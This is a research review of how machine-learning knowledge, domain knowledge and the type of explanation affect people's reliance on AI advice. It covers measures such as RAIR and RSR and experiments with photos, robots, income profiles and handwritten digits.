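# How machine-learning knowledge, training-data information and the number of examples change the use of AI explanations

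## What counts as good reliance on an explanation?

Explainable AI is the field of computer science that develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. A doctor, a loan officer or an ordinary user may use an explanation to decide whether to accept the output beside it. An engineer or an auditor may use one to decide whether the system is fit for use. Researchers test explanations in experiments with people, who differ in what they already know and in what they see on the screen. Comparing those experiments requires a few simple terms and a standard for a good result, and researchers still disagree about the standard.

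### Models, training data and explanations

A model is a program that learns from data, rather than following rules a programmer wrote, and gives predictions, recommendations or answers. The examples it learns from are its training data. For example, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses a public collection of 400 genuine hotel reviews and 400 fake ones written by crowd workers. Its model learned word patterns that distinguish genuine reviews from fake ones, and it labels reviews correctly 86% of the time.

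That 86% accuracy applies to reviews like those in the collection, where crowd workers wrote the fakes. It is a poor guide to how the model will do on a fake review written by a chatbot. Such a review is an out-of-distribution case, an input that differs systematically from the training data. A model can also go wrong by relying on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. For example, if someone had gathered the genuine reviews in winter and the fakes in summer, the word "snow" would help separate them in the collection but would be useless elsewhere.

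When the model labels a new review as fake, the screen also shows an explanation. A feature-based explanation scores or highlights the parts of the input that counted for or against the output. Schemmer and colleagues used LIME, a common technique that estimates how much each word pushed the output one way or the other, and coloured the influential words. An example-based explanation shows other cases, usually similar ones from the training data and often with their true labels. Here it might show three similar reviews, two of them known fakes.

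*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) used the same hotel task with both LIME highlights and short written explanations from ChatGPT. The prompt gave ChatGPT the verdict and asked for an explanation in under 50 words. An explanation produced this way supports the verdict regardless of how it was calculated, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether it describes the actual calculation.

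A user's machine-learning knowledge is their understanding of how people train and test models. Studies establish it by testing participants, looking at their occupation or asking them, and these methods may identify different people as knowledgeable. Domain knowledge is knowledge of the subject the model is applied to. For example, a hotel manager who has read thousands of reviews knows a lot about hotel reviews but may never have heard of training data.

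### Predicting, relying and judging

Experiments on explanations set people different tasks. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a new input. The prediction is correct if it matches that output, even when the model is wrong, so someone who has noticed the "snow" pattern can predict the label perfectly without knowing whether the review is genuine. Reliance is whether a person adopts a single piece of advice or keeps their own answer. The hotel manager may reject a wrong label because the review describes a lobby that does not exist, without understanding anything about how the model works. In model assessment, a person judges the model as a whole, for instance whether a travel site should use it to delete reviews.

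Success at one of these tasks can help with another, but experiments cannot assume that it will. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies and classified these outcomes separately. They listed forward simulation under understanding, and the accuracy of people who decide with AI help under collaboration performance. They listed the detection of undesired model behaviour, which is one part of model assessment, under usability, along with questionnaires on workload and satisfaction.

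### Why stated trust and agreement mislead

Reliance is an action. Asking people how much they trust a system is the easiest way to study it, but this measures an attitude. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts a bank advisor but follows the advice because it still seems like the best option. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time constraints, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

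People's stated reliance on a system can differ widely from their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' stated reliance and their tendency to take the system's recommendations, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even when a paper reports "reliance", it may not have measured behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a dashboard with a chatbot for industrial tasks, measures "intended reliance", which it describes as a stated willingness to rely on the system later. Even a measure of trust that matched behaviour perfectly would not show whether the advice people took was right.

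Agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's, records behaviour, but people often hold the same view before they see any advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that we can't infer reliance from such cases, because the person may have ignored the AI. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes two common measures that address this problem. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. Weight of advice is how far people move a numerical estimate towards the AI's. Someone who first guesses 50, sees the AI's 100 and settles on 75 has moved half the way, which gives a weight of 0.5. Neither measure shows whether people were right to change their answers.

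### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues supply the missing part using a procedure from older research on human advice, in which a person answers alone, sees the advice, and then answers again. They exclude every case where the first answer matches the advice, then calculate a separate fraction for each of the two remaining kinds of case.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right.

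Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer, out of all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1. A low RAIR means that people often reject correct advice (under-reliance), and a low RSR means that they often accept wrong advice (over-reliance). Someone who always follows the AI scores a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never does scores the reverse.

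In an invented example, a person judges 100 reviews, each either genuine or fake, first alone and then with the AI's advice and an explanation of type A or type B. The person keeps the first answer whenever the advice matches it.

| Before the advice | Cases | Right at the end, explanation A | Right at the end, explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 24 | 27 |
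| Only the person right | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Neither right | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 78 |

With explanation A, RAIR is 24/30 = 0.8 and RSR is 4/10 = 0.4. With explanation B, RAIR is 27/30 = 0.9 and RSR is 1/10 = 0.1. Accuracy is 78% with both. Agreement with the AI is 90% with A and 96% with B, so a researcher who treated agreement as success would prefer B. But 60 percentage points of that agreement existed before the person saw any advice, and the extra agreement with B comes from three more errors corrected and three more right answers abandoned.

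Both results are well above the 60% that the person scores alone, but slightly below the 80% that the AI scores alone. According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person with AI advice beats the AI alone only if they keep a right answer against wrong advice more often than they reject right advice. With A, the person keeps 4 right answers and rejects right advice 6 times. With B, the counts are 1 and 3. An explanation that combined B's 27 switches with A's 4 kept answers would bring the score to 81%, just above the AI's.

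A and B give the same accuracy on these 100 reviews, so the choice between them matters only if one kind of error is worse than the other. But the tie depends on this mix of cases, and with a different mix the choice can matter a good deal. Suppose a batch of out-of-distribution cases reverses the middle rows, so that only the person is right in 30 cases and only the AI in 10, while RAIR and RSR stay the same. Accuracy is then 70% with A and 62% with B.

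Schoeffer and colleagues provide another way to tell the two apart. A person who cannot distinguish right advice from wrong will accept both at the same rate. If the AI is right 80% of the time and such a person accepts 90% of its advice, their expected accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. Accuracy with explanation A is four points higher. At B's acceptance rate of 96%, the same calculation gives 77.6%, so B's 78% is about what such a person would achieve. Schoeffer and colleagues warn more generally that equal accuracy can hide opposite behaviour. In one of their hypothetical cases, two aids both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%, one by cutting acceptance of the advice from 50% to 30% and the other by increasing it to 90%.

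RSR also has a practical weakness, because few cases count toward it. In the example only ten do, so each one changes RSR by 0.1. Good models make few errors, and people without domain knowledge catch few of them alone. Researchers therefore tend to show participants more wrong advice than the model would normally give. Schemmer and colleagues chose their test reviews so that a model with 86% accuracy was right on exactly half of them. This provides enough cases to measure RSR, but participants see a much less accurate advisor than the one described.

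### How studies measure reliance now

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews experiments that use behaviour to measure appropriate reliance, which means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. Searches up to December 2025 returned 729 results, and 22 studies met the criteria. The accuracy of the final decision is still the most common measure, used in 16 studies. Thirteen studies report over-reliance and eight report under-reliance. RAIR appears in ten and RSR in nine, a quick uptake for two measures that date from 2023. Agreement and the switch fraction appear in eight each.

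The review groups the studies by how they conceive of appropriate reliance. Ten take what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final answer. Ten take the appropriateness view, on which RAIR and RSR are based. The remaining two use the dominance view, which classifies every combination of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Dropping a wrong answer for right advice is "correct AI reliance" in the appropriateness view but "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view.

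The definitions differ in more than wording, because they give different numbers for the same behaviour. Here are three ways to count over-reliance in the invented example, all allowed by the review's definitions.

| What counts as over-reliance | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers, out of all cases with wrong advice | 16 of 20 (80%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Right first answers given up, out of cases where only the person was right (1 − RSR) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
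| Right first answers given up, out of all first disagreements | 6 of 40 (15%) | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |

Over-reliance rates of 15% in one paper and 80% in another may describe the same behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues add an aggregate definition, under which a person over-relies if they accept a larger share of the AI's advice than is correct. Here, the person accepts 90% of the advice and 80% is correct. But accepting the right amount doesn't prove good judgement. In their example, the AI is right in seven cases out of ten and the person accepts seven of its ten recommendations. The final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven the person accepts.

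Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from the ten reviews that the person and the AI both got wrong. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them because the person was already wrong before seeing the AI's advice, so the advice did not cause the error. That is reasonable for measuring the effect of the advice, but less so for measuring whether an explanation helps people notice bad advice, since each of those reviews was also a chance to notice it. A study can avoid part of the problem by reporting results separately for right and wrong advice, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does after giving an overall score. The paper cautions that a rise in its overall score is not evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

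In 20 of the 22 studies, participants give a first answer before they see the advice. RAIR and RSR can't be calculated without this answer, but asking for it changes the task, because people may stick to what they have already said. Schemmer and colleagues concede that this could have lowered the RAIR in their own data. Schoeffer and colleagues also object that in many real decisions people see the AI's recommendation from the start. Researchers can estimate the missing first answers from other people who worked without advice, but then the resulting RAIR and RSR are also approximate.

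A RAIR and RSR of 1 would give 90% in the example, but people can't achieve this in practice because some model errors follow no pattern that anyone could detect. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a fairer benchmark, which is the best result obtainable by combining the information in the person's own prediction with that in the AI's. It also separates how often people follow advice from their failure to tell good advice from bad, whereas a single over-reliance rate combines the two.

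These measures assume a single piece of advice with one right answer, and Raees and Papangelis find that they have mostly been used on such tasks. They fit language models badly. A chatbot asked about a suspicious hotel review may give arguments on both sides, get two of them right, and change its verdict after a follow-up question. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how much of a model's text people keep, whether they check its sources, and whether they reach their goal. Under their outcome-based definition, people over-rely when they rely on the model and don't get the outcome they wanted. That would work for a factual question, but for a career decision it would also count someone who followed sound advice and had bad luck as over-relying.

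## Does knowing machine learning protect people from wrong advice?

People who build or study models know that a model can be confident and wrong, but the evidence only partly supports the idea that they catch more of its errors than other people do and get more out of its explanations. In a 2020 experiment, the people who knew most about machine learning resisted wrong advice better than most others, but they followed it too. A later study found that AI students read too much into an explanation because it looked like their course material. A bank or a hospital therefore can't count on reducing over-reliance by teaching its staff some machine learning.

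### Two picture tasks and a knowledge test

In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) tested the knowledge of 175 adults and then asked them questions about photographs, with and without a model's advice. They recruited through mailing lists, Reddit and Facebook, and selected applicants to get a mix of backgrounds.

Suresh and colleagues wrote their own knowledge test because no validated one existed. It had 22 multiple-choice questions: three on logic (such as the difference between correlation and causation), eight on maths (such as probability and false positives) and eleven on machine learning. The machine-learning questions ranged from what the field is to regularisation, a technique that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Participants answered the easiest question correctly 76% of the time and the hardest 13% of the time. The researchers combined logic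 and maths into one score and sorted the participants into five groups.

| | Machine-learning score below about 30% | About 30 to 60% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and logic score below 50% | 59 people | 33 people | none |
| Maths and logic score above 50% | 33 people | 31 people | 19 people |

The group with the most machine-learning knowledge is small, and everyone in it is also good at maths. The experiment therefore cannot show how a lot of machine-learning knowledge affects people with weak maths.

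In one task, participants decided which of two similar animals a photo showed, such as a leopard or a jaguar. In the other, they decided which of two photos contained more people. The advice came from two then-current models, a general image classifier and a network that estimates crowd size. These models were right between 72% and 93% of the time, depending on the animals or the type of crowd.

Each person answered 32 questions, eight under each of these conditions:

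- no advice
- the model's advice and nothing else
- the advice with four short videos, which participants could watch or skip
- the advice with the same four videos, which participants had to watch

In the videos, a narrator described the model's architecture, training data, accuracy on that type of question, and output for the question on the screen. For animal questions, the output was the probability the model gave each of the two species. For crowd questions, it was the model's estimate of the number of people in each photo.

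Suresh and colleagues picked the questions by hand so that half of the advice was wrong. Half of the wrong advice came with a warning sign. In the animal task, the sign was that the model gave both species very low and nearly equal probabilities. In the crowd task, it was at least one dark, blurry or distorted photo.

### How much wrong advice people followed

| | Animals | Crowds |
|---|---|---|
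| Answers that matched the advice, when participants could not see it | 50.7% | 50.4% |
| Answers that matched the advice, when they could | 84.4% | 77.5% |
| Right answers without advice | 58.7% | 71.9% |
| Right answers with right advice | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| Right answers with wrong advice | 21.9% | 35.4% |

When people couldn't see the advice, their answers matched it close to 50% of the time because half of it was wrong. When they could see it, they usually followed it. Correct advice brought accuracy to about 90% in both tasks. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 36 percentage points in both, even though people judged crowds correctly more than 70% of the time on their own.

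Suresh and colleagues call this behaviour trust, but it is reliance. We can roughly estimate RAIR and RSR from the answers people gave without advice, if we assume that seeing the advice never pushed anyone away from it. RAIR is then about 0.77 for animals and 0.65 for crowds, and RSR is about 0.38 for animals and 0.50 for crowds. These RSR values mean that when the model contradicted a right answer people would otherwise have given, they dropped that answer between half and two thirds of the time.

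These figures make the advice look more harmful than it would be in normal use, because half of it was wrong and the real models made far fewer errors. Over all the questions with advice, participants were right 56% of the time on animals and 63% on crowds, which is worse than they did alone. If the advice had been right 80% of the time and people had followed it at the same rates, they would have scored about 77% on animals and 79% on crowds, better than they did alone and slightly below the model's 80%. By the same calculation, advice improves people's accuracy when it is right more than about 54% of the time on animals and about 66% on crowds.

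It was also sensible to follow some of the advice. The study gave people no feedback on the advice, so they had no way to learn that half of it was wrong. In the performance videos, they heard the models' real accuracy. Someone who can tell a leopard from a jaguar 59% of the time, and hears that the model is right at least 72% of the time, does best to follow the model unless something in the photo reveals an error. A person with deep knowledge of machine learning would reach the same conclusion.

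The advice with warning signs is therefore better evidence of over-reliance. When a model rates two species almost equally, its choice between them is probably little better than chance, and people should use their own judgement. Participants were more careful when wrong advice came with a warning sign, but they still followed most of it. In the animal task they rejected 9% of the right advice, 15% of the ordinary wrong advice and 28% of the wrong advice with a warning sign. In the crowd task the figures were 10%, 30% and 41%.

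### What knowledge changed

The five knowledge groups did about equally well without advice. With advice, all five agreed with the model more often, and the increase was statistically significant in each group.

When the advice was wrong, the 19 people in the top group gave significantly more right answers than three of the other four groups, but did not differ significantly from the people with high maths scores and medium machine-learning scores. Wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy in the four lower groups in all three conditions with advice, but in the top group the drop was significant only when participants had to watch the videos. The top group may have been largely unaffected by wrong advice in the other two conditions, but with 19 people a real drop could easily fail to reach significance.

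It is also unclear whether the top group was better at telling right advice from wrong. People who are generally wary of models will reject more advice, both wrong and right. Suresh and colleagues report no test of whether the top group also rejected more right advice. There is some evidence that machine-learning knowledge goes with a higher RSR, but no evidence about RAIR.

Suresh and colleagues also conclude that maths and logic may matter as much as machine learning. This conclusion rests mainly on one comparison. Among people with medium machine-learning scores who had to watch the videos, those with high maths scores handled wrong advice better than those with low maths scores. When these people saw advice without videos, maths made no significant difference. Nor did people with medium machine-learning scores do significantly better than those with low scores when their maths scores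 were similar. Maths may help people understand the numbers in the videos. It would be good to repeat the comparison in another sample, since it involves 31 people against 33 in one of three conditions.

These results do not show that knowledge of machine learning caused the difference. Suresh and colleagues compared people who already knew machine learning with people who did not, and these groups differ in other ways. People who study machine learning may already be more sceptical, or more willing to argue with a computer. Those who answered the 22 test questions carefully may also have looked at the photographs more carefully. The groups scored equally without advice, which is some evidence against this last possibility but not against a difference in scepticism, which only matters when there is advice to doubt. An experiment that taught machine learning to people chosen at random would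 show whether knowledge is the cause. Without one, an employer cannot assume that a course would make staff behave like the top group.

### Why self-rated expertise is a poor guide

Before the experiment, participants rated their own machine-learning knowledge from 1 (no knowledge) to 5 (expert). The ratings of people with low test scores were spread almost evenly across all five levels. This group included more self-described experts than either the medium-scoring or the high-scoring group.

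Group sizes explain part of this mismatch. Ninety-two participants had low scores, so an even spread across the self-rating levels would put about 18 of them at each, nearly as many as the whole top group. Suresh and colleagues had also used the self-ratings to choose a varied sample, which would tend to fill every level. Their test was short and unvalidated, so some people with real expertise may have done badly on it. But these factors are unlikely to explain the whole mismatch. A study that sorts people by self-rating may therefore put many beginners among its experts, and could then find no difference between experts and novices even if knowledge matters a good deal.

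### What the videos did

Videos about the model did not help people judge its advice better. Compared with advice alone, compulsory videos increased agreement with the model by 3.7 points for animals and 8 points for crowds, but only the increase for crowds was significant. Optional videos increased agreement by 2.2 and 2.8 points, neither of which was significant. When the advice was wrong, the videos did not bring accuracy back up to the level people reached without advice, in either task or any knowledge group.

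Suresh and colleagues go further and say that all four types of information made people follow the advice more. They compared answers from people who had watched a given video for a question with answers from people who had not. For ordinary wrong advice, agreement was significantly higher after each of the four videos, including the one about training data. For right advice, it was significantly higher only after the videos about accuracy and about the model's output. For wrong advice with a warning sign, agreement was higher after all four videos, but not significantly.

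These comparisons are hard to interpret because participants chose some of the viewing themselves. Someone who has no idea whether an animal is a beaver or a marmot has a reason both to open the videos and to follow the model, so the two will go together even if the videos have no effect. The compulsory condition avoids this problem because Suresh and colleagues assigned the conditions at random. But everyone in it had to watch all four videos, so their effects cannot be separated. The experiment therefore provides reasonable evidence that the four videos together made people follow the crowd model more, but only weak evidence about each type of information.

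People also seem to have made little use of the model's stated accuracy, the most relevant fact they heard. Among those who watched the performance videos, the accuracy the narrator gave for a type of question did not correlate with how readily people followed the advice on it. They followed a model with 72% accuracy about as readily as one with 93%.

Knowledge may have affected how people understood the output video. When the model gave both animals very low probabilities, people in the three groups with high maths scores rejected the wrong advice more often if they had watched the video, while people in the two groups with low maths scores rejected it less often. If this pattern is real, the same two numbers warned some people and reassured others. The evidence is thin, because only two of the ten comparisons across five groups and two tasks were significant. In the animal task, rejection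 rose among people with high maths and medium machine-learning scores, though this only just reached significance. In the crowd task, it fell among people with low scores in both subjects.

### Why students and laypeople misread the same numbers

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI* (explainable AI), offer an account of how numbers can reassure people who cannot interpret them. They compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The students had to do well on a knowledge test and report at least some knowledge of AI. The online workers had to report no knowledge of AI or programming and have taken no AI class. The groups were similar in age and education.

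Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and needed a robot to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots, each of which succeeded once and failed once. The robots moved in exactly the same way and differed only in the text that appeared as they moved:

- One robot gave reasons for its actions in chatty English.
- One robot only stated its actions, for example "I will move right".
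- One robot displayed a set of numbers without labels.

The numbers were Q-values. The robots had learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from the rewards that follow. For each situation, the program learns a Q-value for every possible action, which estimates how much reward that action will bring, and it takes the action with the highest value. Someone who knows this can use the numbers to predict the robot's next move, but not to find out why one action has a higher value than another. Participants did not know what the numbers were or which action each one belonged to.

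Participants ranked the three robots on five scales: how understandable the explanation was, how confident they were that the robot could do its task, how intelligent it was, how friendly it was, and how willing they were to give it a second chance after it failed. They also explained each ranking in writing.

Both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons highest overall, but they differed on the robot that gave numbers and the one that only stated its actions. The students found the numbers harder to understand than the plain statements, yet ranked the robot that gave them as more intelligent. They had equal confidence in these two robots and were equally willing to give them a second chance. The online workers preferred the plain statements to the numbers on every scale except intelligence, where they had no significant preference among the three robots.

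The written answers show that the two groups were impressed by the numbers for different reasons. The students took them as a sign that the robot was following an algorithm, which was equally true of the other two robots. Many students also expected to use the numbers to find faults, though they couldn't yet make sense of them. One wrote that the numbers would be the most useful output for debugging if they knew what the numbers meant. A few students worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest value, and even fewer guessed that the numbers had to do with reward. The rest were relying on a habit from their studies, where working through numbers is usually worthwhile.

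Some of the online workers reasoned in almost the opposite way, taking their own failure to understand the numbers as a sign of superior intelligence. "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent," one wrote. Others associated numbers with precision and thought that words left more room for uncertainty.

Ehsan and colleagues call this faith in numbers unwarranted. This is clear for intelligence, since all three robots ran on the same program and made the same moves. The robot that gave reasons did not deserve its higher ratings either. A language model, of an older type than today's chatbots, had generated its text to sound like a person thinking aloud while doing the same task. The reasons were plausible, but they were not a record of the robot's calculation. The students should have been best placed to suspect this, but they rated that robot highest on all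 five scales.

The online workers also valued the plain statements in a way the researchers had not planned. They liked that the robot did what it said it would do, and took this as a sign that it was working properly. This is a reasonable check on whether a machine is behaving consistently, but it doesn't show whether moving right was a good idea.

Ehsan and colleagues also claim that the students were more inclined to over-trust numbers than the online workers. Across all five scales, students had about 2.15 times the odds of ranking the robot with the numbers higher. The difference between the groups was significant for confidence, second chances and understandability, but not for intelligence, the scale central to the argument. The students' rankings on understandability may have been right, since some of them did understand the numbers better.

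These results are also limited as evidence about wrong advice, because participants received no advice and made no decisions. The study therefore measures a form of model assessment, not reliance. Participants also had to rank the robots without ties, so they could not rate all three as equally intelligent. As with the photographs, the researchers compared existing groups, which they acknowledge may have differed in other ways, such as familiarity with technology. The students were undergraduates who had recently sat exams on reinforcement learning. Engineers who have spent years learning how often numbers are misleading may react differently, although Ehsan and colleagues think that the same habit could help explain why data scientists over-trust tools with numerical output.

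In *Explainability Pitfalls*, an earlier paper based on the same experiment, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) call this kind of problem an explainability pitfall, which is a harmful effect of an explanation that its designers neither intended nor expected. They distinguish it from a dark pattern, which is a design that tricks people on purpose. A pitfall can become a dark pattern if a company learns that unexplained numbers make a product look clever and deliberately adds some. Ehsan and Riedl suggest asking people what-if questions to make them stop and think about an explanation, but they do not test whether this works.

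### Can a language model explain the explanation?

If people misread numbers and charts because they lack the background, an obvious remedy is to explain it in words. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tried this with a current language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In August 2026 they showed 128 people recruited through Prolific seven charts that explained the output of various models. One chart highlighted the part of a circuit board that had led a model to flag a possible defect. Another was a beeswarm plot, which uses the position and colour of many dots to show how each feature affected a model's predictions across a dataset.

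Each participant saw all seven charts twice, once alone and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. About half saw the charts with texts first. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each text from an image of the chart and background on the predictive model and the task. Each text had six parts: what the predictive model does, the type of chart, how to read it, what it shows in this case, an analogy, and what follows in practice. After each chart, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they understood how the predictive model works and that they trusted its prediction.

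With the text, average understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Understanding rose for all seven charts, most of all for the circuit board (0.53 points) and the beeswarm plot (0.41 points), which people had found hardest to understand without the text. Truss and colleagues found similar gains in October 2025 with 63 other people and texts written by the older GPT-4o. The evidence that the texts caused the higher ratings is good, because each person rated every chart both with and without the text, and the order varied.

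It is less clear that the texts improved anyone's understanding, because participants rated their own understanding and took no test of it. Truss and colleagues note that the texts may have helped people form a better picture of the model, or may have sounded logical enough to give them an illusion of understanding. Their data fit both explanations. Statistically, the rise in perceived understanding accounted for 0.239 points of the 0.255-point gain in trust. This does not prove that one led to the other, because the same person gave both ratings for the same chart and the experiment did not vary understanding separately from trust.

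The instructions to GPT-5.6 Sol also asked it to end each text with a section on how the chart helps real users, including any accuracy improvements from the source studies. For the circuit board, participants read that such charts had increased the share of defects inspectors caught from 82% to 93%. Anyone might trust a prediction more after reading that, whether or not they had learned to read the chart. The circuit board was also one of the two charts with the largest gains in trust. A fairer test of the explanation would leave out the success figures or include them for both groups of ratings.

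In the experiment, people who said they rarely used explainability tools gained more understanding and trust from the texts than people who said they used them often. But frequent users of AI in general gained more trust than infrequent users, so "experience with AI" is too broad a category to be useful here. Truss and colleagues suggest that regular users of explainability tools already understood the charts and had less to learn. These users had also given higher ratings overall, which left less room for improvement on a five-point scale.

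Participants reported their own experience, and there is reason to doubt their answers. About 59% said they used explainability tools at least once a week, which seems very high for people from a general recruitment site, since these are mostly specialist tools for people who build or check models. Some participants may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots. Given what Suresh and colleagues found about self-rated expertise, it would be unwise to assume that the frequent users know machine learning.

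If the pattern is right, it also calls for caution, because a fluent text could make a wrong prediction more convincing to people with little experience. The people who gained the most trust were those who said they had the least experience with such charts. In the 2020 experiment, people with little knowledge also tended to do worse on wrong advice when they received more information about the model, though that trend was not significant. The text could also contain errors, since the chart may misrepresent the model and the language model may misread the chart. Truss and colleagues did not vary whether the predictions were right, so they could not see whether trust rose more for good predictions than for bad ones. For high-stakes uses, they recommend also testing comprehension, error detection and actual reliance.

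## Does knowing the subject matter help people judge an explanation?

An explanation helps readers catch an error only if they already have some idea of what the answer or the reasons for it should be. If a model calls a hotel review genuine because it describes the lobby, a manager whose hotel has no lobby will see the mistake, but someone who doesn't know the hotel may find the reason convincing.

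Domain knowledge should help people catch errors more directly than machine-learning knowledge does. In most experiments, people who know the subject are less likely to follow wrong advice, but they are often less likely to follow right advice too. Some people also wrongly believe they know the subject.

### Why an explanation needs a knowledgeable reader

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, turn this idea into a formal argument. They write f(X) for the true answer for an input X and g(X) for the model's answer. The model error is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The explanation comes from g alone, as in LIME and most other common techniques.

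Their first theorem covers forward simulation, in which people predict the model's answer without seeing it. An explanation can help them do this, even if they know nothing about the subject, because it carries information about g.

Under the second theorem, which covers reliance, once people can see the model's answer, the explanation can bring them closer to the true answer or help them recognise an error only if they know something about the subject. The explanation contains nothing about f beyond what the model has learned, and Chen and colleagues assume that the model has already used what it learned to give its best answer. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can therefore do no better than follow the model.

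Their example is an alien who sorts news articles by topic without understanding human language. If the model highlights "basketball" in articles it labels as sport, the alien can learn to predict that label. But the alien sees "basketball" only as a string of symbols and cannot tell whether it relates to sport.

The second theorem is useful because it identifies the knowledge an explanation depends on, although it follows almost directly from its assumptions and real people nearly always know something about the subject. Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of knowledge that can reveal an error. One is relevance, such as knowing that race should not count in predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and the other is mechanism, such as knowing that more education should lower the predicted risk. Designers can also add information from outside the model. For example, even a reader who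 knows nothing about the subject can use the fact that the model is right 90% of the time when a certain word counts heavily.

Knowledge can also mislead people. In one set of hotel reviews, a model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. The word was a real clue in that collection, because all the fakes were about Chicago hotels and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. Most people, relying on common sense, would call a city's name irrelevant and reject the label.

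At the other extreme, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people who already knew the answer to a problem judged an AI's solution most accurately when they saw no explanation. Explanations should be most useful to people who know enough to question the AI's reasons but not enough to find the answer alone.

### What happens when people cannot tell what the features mean

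To test the role of prior knowledge, Chen and colleagues asked 242 people from Prolific to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on a profile that gave only age and level of education. Participants also saw a prediction and an explanation that highlighted one of these two features as more important. The researchers wrote the predictions and explanations themselves rather than using a real model.

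The researchers showed 136 participants the real feature names and replaced "education" and "age" with "feature A" and "feature B" for the other 106. The second group could still see which feature the model had relied on, but had little basis for judging whether it should matter or in which direction. Both groups saw the same set of predictions and highlights, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of what people already believed about income.

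People agreed with the model 54.32% of the time when they knew what the features were and 70.64% of the time when they did not, a large and statistically clear difference. But only the people who saw the real feature names answered questions beforehand about which feature mattered more and how it affected income. Those questions may have made them more attached to their own views.

Chen and colleagues call the higher figure over-reliance, but the experiment measured only agreement with the model and does not show how often its advice was wrong. The 54% figure also depends on the design. Every profile described either someone in their mid-twenties with a master's degree or someone in their late forties with a middle-school education, and half of the predictions went against what education would suggest. Someone who ignored the model and went by education alone would therefore agree with it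 exactly half the time.

Seventy people expected both education and age to raise income, and education to matter more. Their results show which part of the advice they were checking.

| Prediction | Feature highlighted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the person's education | Education | 90.71% |
| Fits the person's education | Age | 83.57% |
| Goes against the person's education | Age | 25.00% |
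| Goes against the person's education | Education | 22.14% |

The first two rows have the same predictions, so the seven-point difference between them is the effect of the explanation. People were a little less willing to accept that a 24-year-old with a master's degree earned a high salary if the model gave the person's age as the reason. Agreement fell far more, by about 60 points, when the prediction went against what people expected. Domain knowledge made these people more critical, mostly because they compared the model's answer with their own and much less because they considered its reasons.

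### Reading familiar and unfamiliar digits

The income task had no right answers, but Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested whether people could recognise actual errors. They used handwritten numbers in the Arabic numerals that English speakers use every day and in the numerals of Kannada, a language spoken in the Indian state of Karnataka. Their 96 participants were native English speakers in the USA, the UK and Ireland.

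An image classifier, about 96% accurate in both scripts, labelled each number. Participants saw each label beside an example-based explanation, made up of the three most similar images from the training data. They judged 21 labels in each script, nine of them wrong, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each label was correct. Before starting each script, they saw a typical image of every numeral with its name, so they had some knowledge of the numerals.

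| | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels recognised as right | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average rating of wrong labels (5 = surely correct) | 2.15 | 3.15 |

The percentages count ratings of 4 or 5 as "right" and 1 or 2 as "wrong". With an unfamiliar script, people still confirmed most of the right labels but missed more than half of the errors. This fits the idea that people need to know the subject to use examples. Three similar images are little help to someone who cannot tell whether a small loop is a quirk of handwriting or makes the symbol a different number.

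This is better evidence about knowledge than most comparisons of experts with novices. The same people judged both scripts, so differences in age, intelligence or attitude to computers cannot explain the result. Some of the Kannada numerals may be harder to tell apart, although Ford and Keane matched the images in the two sets on a standard measure of similarity. Testing people who read Kannada would show whether the result comes from unfamiliarity or from the numerals themselves.

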